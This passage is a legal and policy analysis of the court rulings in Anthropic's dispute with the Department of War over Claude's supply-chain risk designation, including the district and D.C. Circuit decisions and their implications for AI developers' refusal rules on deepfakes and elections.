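On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Much of the evidence on motive came from Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after Hegseth signed the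 designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. This uncertainty is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

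In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result under the 2018 law, ruling two to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it could not alter or switch off a deployed model, but the majority answered that the military would need new versions, which the company shapes through training.

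The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded Claude because the company refused an essential contract term. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March. The majority's explanation is plausible for the exclusion from military systems, but Lin's fits the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott much better, since both went far beyond the disputed term.

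Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the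 wider measures.

### What carries over to rules on speech

Anthropic's two limits would bind a Democratic administration as much as a Republican one, yet Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A developer with an even-handed deepfake rule should likewise expect officials to call the rule partisan, though neutral grounds may help it persuade judges and the public.

Good records should help defend a rule on any subject. Lin relied on months of emails in which Anthropic respectfully explained its limits, the government's acceptance of those limits for two years, and Anthropic's offer to help with a change of supplier.

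The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law is more worrying for developers that sell to the military. If motive is irrelevant, a developer can't defend a refusal by showing that its grounds were neutral. Suppose a military unit wanted a fake broadcast by an enemy commander, and the model refused under its deepfake rule. The department could argue that the developer had denied it a function it needed. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

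The argument would be much weaker against a consumer chatbot's rule. The law concerns the security of the government's supply chain, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A judge has less reason to defer to officials who are angry that a chatbot refuses to fake a candidate's concession.

Anthropic's limits also differed from most refusal rules because they were contract terms about what the military could do with Claude, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Rules on deepfakes, elections and harassment mostly work through training and filters, and affect millions of users who never negotiated a contract. Lin's ruling protects a developer that explains such rules in public, but neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects the refusals themselves.

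The dispute also doesn't show that a smaller company could hold out. A developer that earns half its income from one department might have to choose between keeping its rule and keeping its staff, so it should decide how much it can safely depend on that customer before it signs the contract.
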